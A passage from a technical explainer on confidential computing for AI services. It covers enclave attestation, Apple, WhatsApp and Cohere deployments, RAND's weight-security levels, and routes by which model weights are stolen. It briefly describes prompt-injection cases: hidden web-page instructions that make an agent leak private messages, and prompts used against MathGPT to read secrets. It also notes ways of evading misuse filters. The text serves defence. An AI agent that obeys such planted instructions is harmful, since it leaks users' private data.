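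Revoking a stolen key limits the damage. For firmware flaws, Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which Intel issues updated components, operators install them, and verifiers can then reject machines without them. This does not work for TEE.fail, because fully updated machines are vulnerable too. Someone has to revoke the individual machine's key, but an attacker who extracted it in private has no reason to reveal the theft. Even when a theft is known, customers need to know how quickly verifiers will reject the key, a question that a user named Elod asked Intel on its support forum after TEE.fail.

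With Sakurai's method, an organisation can withdraw its own certificate for a machine at once, without waiting for the chip maker. With Intel's endorsements, the owner can also return the machine to service after a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identifier. Forged reports under the old identifier then no longer match a current endorsement. An owner could therefore reset a machine whenever it changes hands, even without evidence of theft. A reset cannot restore trust in a Milan processor, because its stolen secret is fused into the chip. The owner can only remove the processor from the list of trusted machines and replace it.

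## What remains exposed when the enclave works

If the hardware has no flaws and nobody has stolen an attestation key, an enclave can largely keep users' data private from the service that processes it, as long as outsiders can inspect the software inside. The size and timing of encrypted messages still reveal something about their contents. An enclave is less effective at preventing theft of a model's weights, which it protects only while they are inside it. A thief can look for a copy elsewhere, bribe someone who approves the software, or train an imitation on the model's answers.

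### Private Cloud Compute on Apple's own chips

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple sets five requirements for it:

- **Stateless computation:** a server uses someone's data only to answer their request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical limits enforce the privacy promises, so they do not depend on company rules alone.
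- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check that the servers run the published software.

The original version, described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, runs on servers built around Apple's own chips. Apple left out the remote logins and inspection tools that data-centre staff normally rely on, according to MSPoweruser's *Apple AI cloud*, and gives its engineers only a small set of operating figures. Willison (2024), an independent software developer, called the design extraordinary and asked how Apple could stop a later code change from breaking it. Apple's answer is the public log of software releases, which users' devices check before sending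 data.

IronCore Labs, a security company, describes this version as effectively a confidential computing environment, "though it isn't, really". Apple's servers, like Google's hardened TPU platform, have no untrusted host, because Apple controls all the software and has removed the ways into it.

Outsiders can check much of this, but not everything. Researchers can run a simulated server on a Mac. Apple publishes source code only for certain security-critical components, according to ConductAtlas's listing of its security guide, so researchers have to analyse the rest as compiled programs. Apple also hired Ernst & Young to audit its controls over how it prepares the servers. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers the year to April 2026. Such an audit can cover staff procedures, which attestation cannot measure, but users have to trust the auditor.

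### What changed on Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using outside tools. These servers use Intel TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's own servers remain in use. InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved.

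Apple now uses a host owned by another company, the situation enclaves are designed for. It does not rely on confidential computing alone because, it says, someone with privileged access outside the confidential virtual machine could still attack it, for example through side channels. Apple therefore counts everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application as part of the trusted computing base.

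An enclave's trusted computing base normally excludes the host. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes an open-source host stack, built by Apple and Google, that outsiders can inspect. To spy on the enclave's memory accesses, an attacker first has to get malicious software onto the host. That is harder if staff have no way to log in and the host's software is open to inspection.

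Apple also limits the damage from a flaw in its own server software. A separate process reads each request's network data first, so a malicious request has to break out of that process before it can reach anything else. Apple restarts the shared inference software after a short time, which removes any intruder or leftover data. Apple keeps the attested keys in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

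Users' devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google cannot substitute its own. Apple has promised to publish all the binaries and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. But it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer of 2026, so the earliest requests may have had weaker protection.

### WhatsApp and Cohere

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to let WhatsApp users apply AI to their messages, for example to summarise them, without letting Meta or WhatsApp read them. It uses confidential virtual machines and GPUs in confidential mode. An outside relay hides the user's internet address, and the app checks the server's attestation against a ledger kept by another company. The design is similar to Apple's on Google Cloud, but Meta runs the service itself.

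Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells to businesses, offers Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment of its models. In September 2026, Cohere added an encrypted version at no extra charge. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the encrypted version combines Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere registers the approved measurements with Intel Trust Authority, which checks each virtual machine against them at start-up.

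| Service | Who should be unable to read the data | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, own chips | Apple's staff | The user's device, and researchers using published binaries and some source code |
| Apple on Google Cloud | Apple's and Google's staff | The user's device, and researchers, who can also inspect the host's source code |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Meta, WhatsApp and the relay | The user's app, with the help of an outside ledger |
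| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted | Cohere, the cloud provider and the cluster's operator | The customer and Intel, but outside auditors only once Cohere publishes its code |

Cohere's promise is currently the hardest to verify. A customer can confirm that the server runs the software Cohere approved, but until Cohere publishes the code, as it plans to do, the customer cannot rule out that this software records prompts. A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the verification happens on every request or only when the machine starts. The director also said that data stays protected on the connections between processors and GPUs. That protection would not cover the unencrypted NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs if a customer's model is spread over several of them.

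### What leaks about users anyway

Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. If a server sends each token in a separate message and encryption adds 22 bytes, a 25-byte message contains a three-letter token. Anyone watching the network can collect these lengths and may be able to guess the topic of a long answer. NCC Group noted the same weakness in Google's Private AI Compute.

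A service can prevent most of this, using little bandwidth, by padding every message to a fixed size. With 64-byte messages, a 1,000-token answer sent one token at a time takes up only 64 kilobytes. The observer can still count the messages and measure how long the answer took, unless the service also sends tokens in large groups or extends answers to standard lengths.

Timing can also reveal one user's data to another. Many server programs keep the processed form of recent prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way, which makes the first token arrive sooner. An attacker could guess the beginning of someone else's prompt, send it and see whether the answer starts unusually fast. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this but makes the GPUs process more text.

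Error logs can also expose prompts. A server program might log a prompt that it fails to process, and if the log leaves the enclave, the operator can read the prompt. Attestation will not detect this, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that data owners be able to audit whether the program saves, copies or logs their data in a way that allows later access. Without such an audit, users still have to trust the model's owner, even if they no longer have to trust the cloud provider.

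The enclave also can't protect data that the model sends out. An AI agent that books a trip has to give the airline a name and dates, and one that searches the web reveals its search terms. The agent may reveal more than the task requires. A web page could contain hidden instructions to include the user's private messages in the next search, and the enclave would carry out the search like any other.

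OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released software in June 2026 that addresses part of this problem. Converge Digest's *OPAQUE Launches Open Framework for Verifiable AI Agents and Secure MCP* (2026) describes tools that verify an agent's identity and create records of its actions that others can check. These tools can help show whether an agent followed an approved policy. But recording a search does not erase the data the search engine received, so limiting what the agent may send, and to which tools, protects better.

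### Private prompts and the detection of misuse

A provider that can't read prompts can't see whether someone is using its model to plan a cyberattack. RAND defines five security levels, and from the third level up it recommends that developers of valuable models monitor queries both automatically and by hand. It recommends looking for attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, questions about dangerous subjects and signs that someone is copying the model. It also recommends combining evidence from all of a user's sessions, and from all users at a given time, because an attacker can spread suspicious queries over many small sessions or false accounts.

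Many customers want the opposite. According to Kerner, NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in 2026 after a change to its data-retention policy. Booz Allen barred the models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. That work is legitimate, but an automated filter could easily mistake it for misuse, and the prompts might reveal unpatched weaknesses in a client's systems. These customers value proof that the provider can't look at such prompts more than a promise that it won't.

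The most practical compromise is to run the filter inside the enclave. A second model checks each prompt and answer, blocks those it judges dangerous, and never shows the text to anyone. Google's Private AI Compute already checks answers in this way, on a protected server of its own. This satisfies RAND's demand for automated blocking but leaves several difficulties:

- **Manual review:** if the filter blocks a harmless prompt, no employee can look at it and correct the mistake. The user could choose to disclose the prompt as part of an appeal.
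- **New attacks:** staff can't study the harmful prompts that got past the filter, so they have to find its weaknesses through their own tests.
- **Evidence from several sessions:** a server that keeps nothing can't notice a pattern over weeks. The enclave could store a count of blocked requests per account without the text, but this weakens the promise to keep nothing.
- **Secrecy of the filter:** if the provider publishes the filter, attackers can practise against it. If it keeps the filter secret, users can't tell whether it also looks for, say, criticism of a government.

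The last problem is most serious if the filter reports users to the provider. Even one yes-or-no signal per request can reveal someone's politics if the provider chooses what triggers it. A public program could restrict the filter to blocking requests, and a public log could show each time the provider replaces the filter. Users would know that the filter had changed, but not what it looks for.

Providers can also limit how much each person uses the model without reading any requests or responses. They could give every account a fixed number of anonymous tokens per day, each good for one request. This slows anyone who needs millions of answers but does not stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

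How much monitoring a provider should give up depends on the model. Private prompts carry little risk if the model can only summarise messages. For sufficiently capable models, RAND advises against offering any separate interface that bypasses monitoring. A provider that follows this advice could offer an enclave with a filter inside, but not one without any monitoring.

### What RAND asks of an enclave that holds weights

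RAND's fourth security level is meant to withstand leading cyber-capable institutions, and its fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states. RAND included confidential computing at the fourth level, even though it considered the technology immature on GPUs, because the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. The table compares RAND's requirements with current products.

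| Level | RAND's demand | Do current products meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The enclave resists physical attacks | No. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude such attacks at least in part |
| 4 | The key to the weights originates in the enclave and never leaves it | Possible, but owners have to build the key service themselves |
| 4 | Only audited, signed code runs, and it outputs nothing but the model's answers | Partly. Attestation identifies the code, but NVIDIA's firmware and parts of its software are closed |
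| 5 | The weights themselves exist only inside enclaves | No. Owners normally keep encrypted copies in cloud storage |
| 5 | The hardware allows only inference and limited fine-tuning | No. GPUs run any program that the software in the enclave sends them |
| 5 | A tamperproof case surrounds the enclave | No. Data-centre GPUs have nothing comparable |

The requirement for audited code may be hard to meet. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning software such as PyTorch and NVIDIA's CUDA can be made reliably secure, because it is too flexible or depends on too many other programs. An owner would have to write a much smaller server program or spend a great deal on securing the existing software.

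At the fifth level, RAND proposes a machine-learning version of the tamper-resistant hardware security modules that store cryptographic keys. The module would hold the weights and have no function for releasing them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It asks for a casing that meets "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which is probably an error because the standard has only four levels. RAND also allows a completely isolated network instead, but expects companies to need the modules for any model that serves customers.

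The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeats RAND's requirements for the fourth level. Dan Lahav, who leads Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), is also an author of the RAND report, so the agreement is not independent support. Work on the fifth level continues, and the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in 2026. In the undated talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimates that most leading developers are finishing the second level and moving to the third, and that a few may have started on the fourth.

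### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a company's secret model on their own machines. The customer is then the host, and the model's owner needs protection from the customer. OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard still in preview, for this purpose in September 2026.

The manifest is a signed file that accompanies the encrypted weights, identifies them, and lists the server programs and hardware that may decrypt them. Both the model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, must sign it. The key service then checks attestation and delivers the key in much the same way as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. The permission also expires, and an enclave that does not renew it in time must stop serving the model and erase the key.

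OPAQUE's Imran Siddique demonstrates the check in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The program released the key when Siddique submitted an approved measurement and refused a second request because its measurement was not on the manifest's list. Both requests used synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, without model weights or an enclave. The demonstration therefore shows that the program applies its list correctly, but not that the system protects a model.

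The standard's public test suite has the same limitation, because its 91 tests use made-up processor certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had also run the exchange on real hardware, using an H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers in two clouds. That is better evidence, but an owner should still test the exact machine the customer will use.

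Renewal depends on details that the standard leaves to whoever deploys it. The enclave needs a clock that the customer can't slow down, or an expired permission could seem valid. The server program also has to erase the key and the decrypted weights from memory. Siddique notes that a change of status in the Python software does not prove that the program has erased them. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the manifest does not stop a customer from using it.

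### Thefts that an enclave does not stop

The company with the 70-billion-parameter model may do everything right during inference and still lose its weights.

**Copies from training.** Training usually produces unencrypted weights outside an enclave. It also leaves checkpoints, which are copies saved along the way. A thief who finds a late checkpoint gets a model almost as good as the finished one. Researchers make further copies for experiments, and RAND warns that security teams may not know these copies exist. In one of RAND's examples, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data in 2023, including backups of employees' computers, through a link that granted too much access. A developer can delete unneeded copies and keep the rest in a few guarded places. It could also train inside enclaves, but the cost of doing this on many machines is still unknown.

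An enclave does not protect against a corrupted build system. Attackers once replaced a component of PyTorch's preview version with a malicious package that stole data from the machines that installed it. If such a package gets into the company's enclave image before the company approves the image, the measurement covers the malicious code, and the key service releases the key to it. Reproducible builds do not help if the attacker has altered the source code on a developer's computer, because every party then builds the same malicious program.

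New measurements need approval from an authorised signer, who could also approve a program that leaks the weights. RAND estimates that a cybercrime syndicate would have a 60% to 80% chance of success with bribery or persuasion, and the most capable states more than 80%. The recruiter can pretend to be anyone, such as a campaigner for openness, so even a loyal employee may help. Requiring signatures from two organisations, as the Weight Custody Manifest does, makes this harder. RAND also recommends delaying sensitive changes by at least 24 hours to give others time to object.

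**Flaws in the serving code.** An attacker who can take over the server program with a specially written request does not need access to the host. RAND describes an attack on MathGPT, an application that turned questions into Python code, in which attackers used prompts to gain access to its environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. If the server ran inside an enclave, an attacker who took it over could read the decrypted weights and send them out over an encrypted connection, and the host's security software could not see what the connection carried.

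The company could still see how much data the server sends. A server that produces 2,000 tokens per second sends about 8 kilobytes of text per second. If the company's network hardware allows no more than that, copying the model's 140 gigabytes of weights takes about 200 days instead of two minutes. A version compressed to half a byte per weight would still take 51 days, and customers would notice that the server had stopped answering them because the copying would use all the permitted bandwidth.

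RAND's own limit for the fourth level is stricter. It suggests that everything leaving the protected area in a year should total at most 5% of the size of the weights, or 7 gigabytes for this model. A busy server would reach that limit in ten days. RAND writes that the threshold needs more research, and it seems unworkable for a small, popular model.

**Imitation from outputs.** In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The weights never leave the enclave, but the imitator gets some of their value. An attacker may also try to calculate the weights from the answers. Researchers have extracted one layer from each of several OpenAI models through the public interface. When RAND interviewed experts about extracting a whole model, their opinions ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

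The main defences against model extraction are to limit the number of queries, watch for unusual patterns and withhold details such as the probability of each token. IETF's *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (draft, September 2026) proposes using attestation to enforce limits on such details. This could stop an attacker from bypassing the limits, but imitators can still learn from ordinary answers. Hidden prompts make imitators harder to catch, because a provider that can't read or link requests may not notice that thousands of accounts are working through the same list of questions.

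A competitor that learns how a company trained its model may not need the weights. RAND (2026) has extended its framework to protect this knowledge. Most of the knowledge is in the company's code, documents and employees' heads, which an inference enclave does not protect.

| Threat | Effect of a working enclave | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator copies the host's memory | Stopped | The accelerator needs an enclave too |
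| Host starts an altered server program | Stopped | The key service must accept only current, approved measurements |
| Host observes memory accesses and timing | Made harder | Software that hides its access patterns, and a host open to inspection |
| Observer guesses topics from message sizes | Unaffected | Padding and grouping of messages |
| Approved program logs prompts | Made harder | Outsiders must be able to audit the code |
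| Outside tools receive private data | Unaffected | Limits on what an agent may send |
| User misuses the model | Unaffected, but harder to detect | A filter inside the enclave |
| Thief finds a copy left from training | Unaffected | Deletion and central storage |
| Attacker corrupts the build system | Made harder | Reproducible builds and source-code review |
| Authorised signer approves a malicious program | Unaffected | Several signers and a waiting period |
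| Attacker exploits a flaw in the serving code | Unaffected | A small program and a cap on outgoing data |
| Competitor imitates the model from its answers | Unaffected | Limits on queries and detection of unusual patterns |
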